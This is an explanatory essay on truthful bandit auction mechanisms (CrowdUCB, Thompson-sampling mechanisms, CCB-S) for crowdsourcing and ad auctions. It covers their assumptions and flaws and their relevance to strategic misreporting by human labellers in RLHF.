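This does not contradict the T^(2/3) theorem for deterministic auctions, because CrowdUCB promises less. Honesty has to be optimal only when the other workers are honest, and only under three assumptions about what workers know and want:

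- They hold the same beliefs about their quality as the buyer.
- They do not know T.
- They will not give up a sure gain now for a possible gain later.

The result depends most on the last assumption. A's payment is low partly because B has done few tasks, which gives B a large optimistic margin. If A overprices and B does the next 100 tasks with the same success rate, B's margin shrinks, and A's next payment would be about 0.91 instead of 0.67. She would lose about 17 in profit while she waited, but that might be worthwhile if many tasks remained. Jain and colleagues rule this out by arguing that a worker who doesn't know T will not risk a confirmed profit. This assumes she is cautious, since she could expect a long run of work without knowing T.

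Chen and colleagues point out that payments which are right for each round do not ensure honesty over time under UCB, because a bid also changes what the buyer learns. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) study an auction in which language-model providers compete to answer queries without knowing T or their rivals' costs and qualities. They show formally that a provider gets the best worst-case payoff by bidding its current estimate of its own cost, so a cautious provider has reason to bid honestly. A provider that cares about its average payoff may still do better by misreporting.

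### Workers who know how good they are

A worker who knows her own quality can exploit CrowdUCB's blocks. If her record overstates her quality, she can underprice to win a longer block, during which new failures don't reduce her pay. If her record understates her quality, she prefers a shorter block so that the buyer updates her record sooner.

Jain and colleagues proved that such a worker can gain at most

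ε = √2·M·B·(ln T)^(3/2)

in total by misreporting, where B is the longest block. They kept the assumption that she won't sacrifice a sure gain. For M = 2, B = 10 and a million tasks, ε is about 1,450, or 0.0015 per task.

The constant printed in the theorem is slightly too small, because it omits a term of about (M + c_max)/3 that appears at the end of the proof, where c_max is the highest possible cost. The 1/3 in that term should be about 1.08, the sum of 1/t⁴ over all t. Neither error affects how the bound grows with T. The assumption of a fixed B matters more, because blocks tend to lengthen as a worker's record grows and a run of failures moves her average less, so the buyer would have to cap their length.

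In simulations with ten workers, random costs and qualities, and a reward of 2, CrowdUCB's regret matched UCB1's exactly, as the theory requires. On a single fixed record of right and wrong answers, the lottery method's total payment varied widely across 1,000 runs with r = 0.1, while CrowdUCB's was the same every time.

### Thompson sampling and short-sighted workers

*Thompson Sampling Based Mechanisms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Ghalme, Jain and colleagues, 2017) replaced the optimistic margins with Thompson sampling. Before each task, the buyer draws a random quality θ for each worker from current beliefs about her. The worker with the largest M·θ − b gets the task. Draws for a worker with a short record vary widely, so she sometimes gets a task that lets the buyer learn more about her quality. Regret is again of order ln T if workers are honest and the best worker leads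 by a fixed amount.

The group proposed two payment rules. One, TSM-R, pays the highest price at which the winner would still have won, given the draws. Suppose M is 50, A draws 0.92 and asks 20, and B draws 0.85 and asks 18.50. Each worker's score is M times the draw, minus the asking price. A scores 26 and B scores 24, so A wins and receives 22. Her price affects whether she wins but not how much she receives if she does, so honesty is optimal within the round whatever the draws. An honest worker also never loses money.

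TSM-D makes payments steadier by basing them on average success rates instead of the draws. But the draws may select a worker whose average success rate is too low for the payment to cover her cost. To make such a shortfall unlikely, TSM-D adds 2M(e₁ + e₂) to the payment, where e₁ and e₂ are the margins √(4γ ln t/N) for the winner and the runner-up, and γ is a constant of at least 1.

Ghalme and colleagues state that TSM-D is truthful within a round with high probability, but the addition breaks this property. Suppose two workers each have 900 successes in 1,000 tasks and a cost of 20, with M = 50, γ = 1 and t = 2,000. The addition is about 35, so the winner receives about 55 for a task worth 45 to the buyer on average. A worker whose draw is too low to win honestly can bid zero, win the task and make a profit of about 35. Ghalme and colleagues treat this profit as unlikely in their proof,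 but in this example it is certain.

IISc's summary, *Can we make Thompson sampling work for mechanism design for stochastic multi-armed bandits?*, presents TSM-D as the group's main contribution, but the paper itself presents TSM-R, which is much sounder, as the main one.

Even TSM-R is truthful only within a round. As with CrowdUCB, a worker may gain by losing now if what the buyer learns about her rivals raises her later payments. The group therefore assumes that workers consider only the current round, supposing that they are risk-averse and know neither T nor future events. It concedes that a risk-averse worker with some idea of the future might still overprice if the expected reward were large enough.

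For TSM-R, the paper proves that the variance of a worker's payoff is eventually at most M²/6 if the workers' possible rewards overlap. With M = 50, that allows a standard deviation of about 20. The paper's comparison table gives a limit of zero. The simulations support that limit, but the theorem does not prove it. The simulations used two workers with qualities of 0.87 and 0.90 and repeated each auction 1,000 times on a fixed record of successes. The better worker's payoff varied least under TSM-D, slightly more under TSM-R and far more under the lottery method with r = 0.2.

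The table below compares the mechanisms. The logarithmic rates assume honest workers and a fixed gap. For CCB-S, this is the gap between each group's error and the target. For the other mechanisms, it is the gap between the best worker and the rest.

| Mechanism | What workers may know | When honesty is optimal | Regret | Variability of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCB-S with lottery | All future answers, but not the buyer's draws | On average over the draws, for every record of answers | ln T, if r shrinks with T | Very high; bonuses grow as 1/r |
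| CrowdUCB, quality unknown to workers | Past results, but not T | If others are honest and nobody gives up a sure gain | ln T | None for a given record of answers |
| CrowdUCB, quality known to workers | Past results and their own quality, but not T | Approximately, under the same conditions; total gain from lying of order (ln T)^(3/2) if blocks are capped | ln T | None for a given record of answers |
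| TSM-D | Past results, but not T or future events | Not guaranteed, even within a round | ln T | Lowest in the Thompson-sampling simulations |
| TSM-R | Past results, but not T or future events | Within each round, for every set of draws | ln T | Low in simulations; proven limit of M²/6 |

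## What does this work mean for robust and trustworthy AI?

Narahari has said little in public about the dangers of AI. In a December 2024 interview with CONNECT, IISc's magazine, he said that "every modern technology has dangers associated with benefits", and that people should draw the benefits while guarding against the dangers. He called AI's influence on almost every walk of life unprecedented, then added that earlier technologies had shown the same trait. He also described mechanism design as designing games in which players serve social goals by following their own interests, but did not offer it as a remedy for the dangers of AI.

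His other statements concern teaching and research. According to his news page at the Game Theory Lab, he chaired an IISc committee on the use of AI tools. In *Emerging AI Tools for Education and Research* (Devarajan, Gadgil and colleagues, 2024), its ten members advised against a ban, asked researchers to disclose their use of the tools and held users responsible for checking the output. The news page runs to March 2026 and lists a keynote on AI in agriculture but no talk on AI risk. His public record on AI risk is thin and includes no position on catastrophic risk or regulation.

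The auction papers suggest that when the people who supply data gain from what a system learns, its accuracy depends on their incentives as well as on statistics. Crowdsourced labels are the most direct case. Jain and colleagues first presented their quality-assurance mechanism as a way to buy yes-or-no labels, and developers train many AI systems on labels of this kind. Its guarantee covers only the accuracy of the labels, not the behaviour of a model trained on them.

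### What honest bids leave out

In all the group's auctions, an agent can lie about only one thing, her value or her cost. Her click rate or quality is a fixed probability that she cannot change, and the results the engine or buyer sees are genuine. *A Truthful Budget Feasible Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Time Critical Tasks* (Biswas, Jain and colleagues, including Narahari, 2015) states these assumptions plainly. In its model, a buyer with a budget B gives out similar tasks one at a time, each with a deadline, and can check each result as soon as the deadline passes. Only the workers' costs are private. The mechanism's regret is of order B^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, and no deterministic truthful mechanism for the problem can do better than order B^(2/3).

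Real workers can also choose how hard to try. Under CCB-S, the quality-assurance mechanism, the buyer eventually stops learning and keeps the same group for all remaining tasks. A worker in that group could give an honest price, work carefully until the learning stops, and then guess, and the buyer would keep paying her. If one of three workers who are each right 90% of the time starts guessing, the accuracy of their majority vote drops from 97.2% to 90%.

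Advertisers can exploit the same gap in search auctions with false clicks. In the earlier example, A bid 2 and got 10 clicks, while B bid 1 and got 30, so B won. If A arranges 20 false clicks on her own ad during the rotation, when clicks are free, she wins by 60 to 30 and pays 1.00 for each later click, which is worth 2 to her. The engine then shows an ad worth a third less than B's. Honest bidding is still A's best choice given the recorded clicks, so the truthfulness theorem holds, but it covers only her bid. Δ-UCB also has a free rotation and is open to the same trick.

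The guarantees also cover only one agent lying at a time. In the earlier example, a worker asks 0.40 for a task, her rival asks 0.70, and the price cap is 1. If the rival agrees to ask for 1 instead, the worker's payment for bidding truthfully rises from 0.70 to 1, and the two can share the extra 0.30. The Game Theory Lab has studied collusion separately from the auctions, in a project on coalitions in online discussion forums listed on its *Research Snippets* page.

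One person may also pose as several agents. An advertiser who enters the same ad under three names gets three turns in a free rotation. In a labelling market the harm may be greater, because the error formulas assume that workers make mistakes independently. If one person with 90% accuracy gives the same answer from three accounts, the formulas would give their majority vote an accuracy of 97.2%, when it is really still 90%.

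Whether planning ahead is a problem depends on the auction. In Δ-UCB and CCB-S, each agent bids once, at the start, so she has no later bids to plan, and the truthfulness guarantee covers her total payoff. CrowdUCB and the Thompson-sampling mechanisms take new bids as they run, and rely on agents being cautious or short-sighted. The mechanism by Biswas and colleagues takes bids only once, but they define truthfulness task by task, arguing that workers who don't know the budget will try to maximize their gain on each task.

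Irrational agents damage performance more than truthfulness. If honest bidding is a worker's best choice whatever the others bid, a rival's mistake gives her no reason to lie. But the regret bounds assume that everyone bids honestly, and a mistaken bid can still send tasks to the wrong worker.

### Agents who can coast

*Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2025) studies both effort and irrationality. In its model, agents don't bid on price or receive payments. In each of T rounds, a platform picks one of several agents, whose work has a random value between 0 and 1. Before handing the work over, the agent can spend effort to improve it, up to a personal maximum, or save effort by making it worse. Her payoff is the number of times the platform picks her minus her total effort. At least one agent is honest,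 meaning she never makes her work worse.

Their fallback guarantee is that, however the other agents behave, the platform's average reward per round will be at least the natural average of the best honest agent, minus a shortfall that vanishes as T grows. The ordinary UCB algorithm achieves this, as does ε-greedy, which usually picks the agent with the best record and occasionally picks one at random. Both algorithms soon stop picking an agent whose work gets worse, so nobody can keep a fixed share of the rounds without performing at the honest agent's level.

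An algorithm that explores for a while and then commits to one agent has no protection against that agent reducing its effort afterwards. Exploration-separated auctions such as Δ-UCB stop learning after the exploration phase. This restriction protects honest bidding, but it also means the search engine cannot respond if the winner's performance later falls.

Esmaeili and colleagues also consider agents who are strategic and rational. Suppose everyone knows the highest performance level that any agent can reach, and at least two agents can reach it. UCB then has an equilibrium in which all of those agents always perform at that level. If there are enough of them, no equilibrium gives the platform less. For example, three are enough if the top level is 0.9 and these agents average 0.6 without effort. When nobody knows the top level, the platform can begin with a round of bidding, in which agents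 show how well they can perform, and announce the second-highest result. It then gets that level in equilibrium.

These promises are weaker than a guarantee that truthfulness is an agent's best choice regardless of what others do. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that no algorithm with low regret can make top performance an agent's best choice in every situation, since the best agent may prefer to do just enough to beat the runner-up. Their equilibrium also allows agents to gain by deviating, as long as the gains become negligible relative to their total payoff.

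A mechanism can fail badly if it relies on equilibrium alone. One such mechanism permanently drops any top bidder whose work falls short even once. In equilibrium, this earns the platform a high reward. But in an example where every agent is honest but slips with a small fixed probability each time, the platform almost certainly ends up with a negligible reward per round. A buyer of human labels should expect such slips.

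Collusion and fakery remain harder to handle. The equilibrium results assume that agents see neither whom the platform picks nor which round it is, which makes it difficult for them to coordinate. Esmaeili and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 result by Braverman and co-authors, in which agents who tacitly collude can keep nearly all the rewards. The 2025 model also assumes that agents' improvements are real. For fake improvements, such as false clicks, Esmaeili and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Feng, Parkes and Xu that UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling still perform well if the total fakery by weaker agents grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

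### Misreported preferences in language-model training

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward function to their choices, and the model learns to give answers that score well on it. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, annotators who understand how the developer combines their choices may have reason to misreport their preferences.

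*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem without payments. Each of k labellers compares n fixed pairs of answers. Her reward from an answer is a weighted sum of d known features, and the larger the difference in reward between two answers, the more likely she is to choose the one with the higher reward. A strategic labeller chooses as if her weights were different. The developer wants a policy (a rule for choosing answers) that maximizes the labellers' average reward. An algorithm is strategyproof if honest labelling gives each labeller her highest expected reward, whatever data the others supply.

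One example has two labellers and two possible answers. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1's true reward | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 2's true reward | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 1's reward if she pretends to dislike the second feature | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after her misreport | 0.50 | 0.75 |

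The algorithm picks a if both labellers are honest. If labeller 1 misreports, it picks b, which raises her true reward from 0.50 to 0.75. In larger examples, one strategic labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating her view of a feature that nobody cares about.

Their main theorem shows that a strategyproof algorithm, which gives labellers no reason to lie, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of labellers. The proof turns the training problem into a vote and applies a classic theorem on voting, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. A fixed voter may want what everyone else dislikes, and the two fixed options may both be poor. Collecting more comparisons does not raise the limit. In the single-slot ad auction, by contrast, the loss per round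 from requiring honesty shrinks towards zero as the auction runs longer.

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues relax strategyproofness and restrict the problem. Their algorithm estimates each labeller's weights and takes the median for each feature. If three labellers give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5, and it stays there if the third labeller claims a weight of 5. The average would rise from 0.53 to 1.90. Because the estimates are uncertain, the algorithm considers all the medians that fit the data and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them.

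Leaving out constants and logarithms, a labeller can gain at most about √(d/n) by misreporting, multiplied by a factor that is large if her comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve this bound. The loss in average reward is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also depends on coverage. Doubling the number of labellers reduces the first term, but each labeller must then make four times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing.

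The result relies on strong assumptions. Rewards must be linear in known features, and the policy must be able to adjust the average amount of each feature independently. The first term shrinks only if the median of the labellers' weights approaches their mean. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34, but the median is −0.1 however many labellers take part, so the policy avoids a feature that the group values on average.

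A later paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), gives a more reassuring account of standard RLHF. It attributes the opportunity for manipulation to randomness in the labels. A labeller who only leans towards an answer can gain by always choosing it, but one who already always chooses the answer she prefers cannot exaggerate her preference any further. The effect of this randomness shrinks exponentially as labellers become more decisive, so it matters most on contested questions, where people waver.

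Debmalya Mandal of the University of Warwick, who co-wrote the strategyproof RLHF paper, also wrote with Narahari on multi-slot auctions in 2014 and on budgets in 2015. The Game Theory Lab's *Masters (Coursework)* page lists both his 2013 project on the auctions and his post at Warwick. The link is personal and doesn't prove influence, since the RLHF paper cites none of the group's bandit work.

### What carries over from the auctions

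The general approach of mechanism design carries over to trustworthy AI. In both fields, researchers specify what a participant knows and wants, ask whether she could gain by lying, and measure how much performance is lost by ensuring honesty. They also accept approximate truthfulness when exact truthfulness would reduce performance too much.

The payment formula carries over much less well. It works for agents whose private information is a single number, and it makes them pay for what a higher bid gains them. A labeller's private information includes a weight for every feature, and she can exaggerate without penalty if there are no payments. Some researchers have proposed payment rules for training with human feedback, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

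The auctions also depend on results that the engine or buyer can check. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies a case where labels can be checked too. In its model, a navigation company asks drivers which of two traffic reports is right and later compares their answers with data from road sensors. Drivers whose answers prove accurate get more weight in later rounds. Since drivers want influence, honest reporting is their best choice, and regret over T rounds is of order √T without payments.

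Hao and Duan also prove that a median has regret proportional to T in this setting, even if everyone is honest, because it never gives full credit to the most accurate driver. This doesn't conflict with the case for medians in RLHF. The company wants to find out who is right about a road, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues want a compromise among people with different values, and they can't use a sensor to check whose values are correct.

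When there is no known correct answer to check against, a buyer can pay people according to how their answers relate to those of others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) suggests that these older methods, known as peer prediction, could help elicit honest feedback for RLHF. They need careful design, because paying for agreement alone would also reward labellers who all chose the first of two answers without reading either.

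Better incentives also can't reveal a preference that a labeller doesn't have. An advertiser in Narahari's auctions knows what a click is worth to her, but a labeller who faces a hard moral question may have no settled answer to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotations express no stable view. In an analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

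### Fairness is a separate property

Narahari has also worked on fairness in bandit problems, notably in *Achieving fairness in the stochastic multi-armed bandit problem* (2021), with Vishakha Patil, Ganesh Ghalme and Vineet Nair. Here, a fair algorithm guarantees each option a minimum share of the rounds, even one that looks inferior. Truthfulness means that no one can gain by lying, and an auction can have either property without the other. Suppose two advertisers value a click at 2 and 1, and their ads have the same known click rate. A second-price auction is truthful but never shows the second advertiser's ad. If the search engine instead reserves a fifth of the rounds for each advertiser and sells the rest to the highest bidder at her own bid, both get their minimum share, but the first advertiser has a reason to bid less than 2. The search engine can achieve both properties by giving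 away the reserved rounds regardless of bids and selling the others at the second price. It then shows the less valuable ad in a fifth of the rounds, which reduces social welfare by a tenth.
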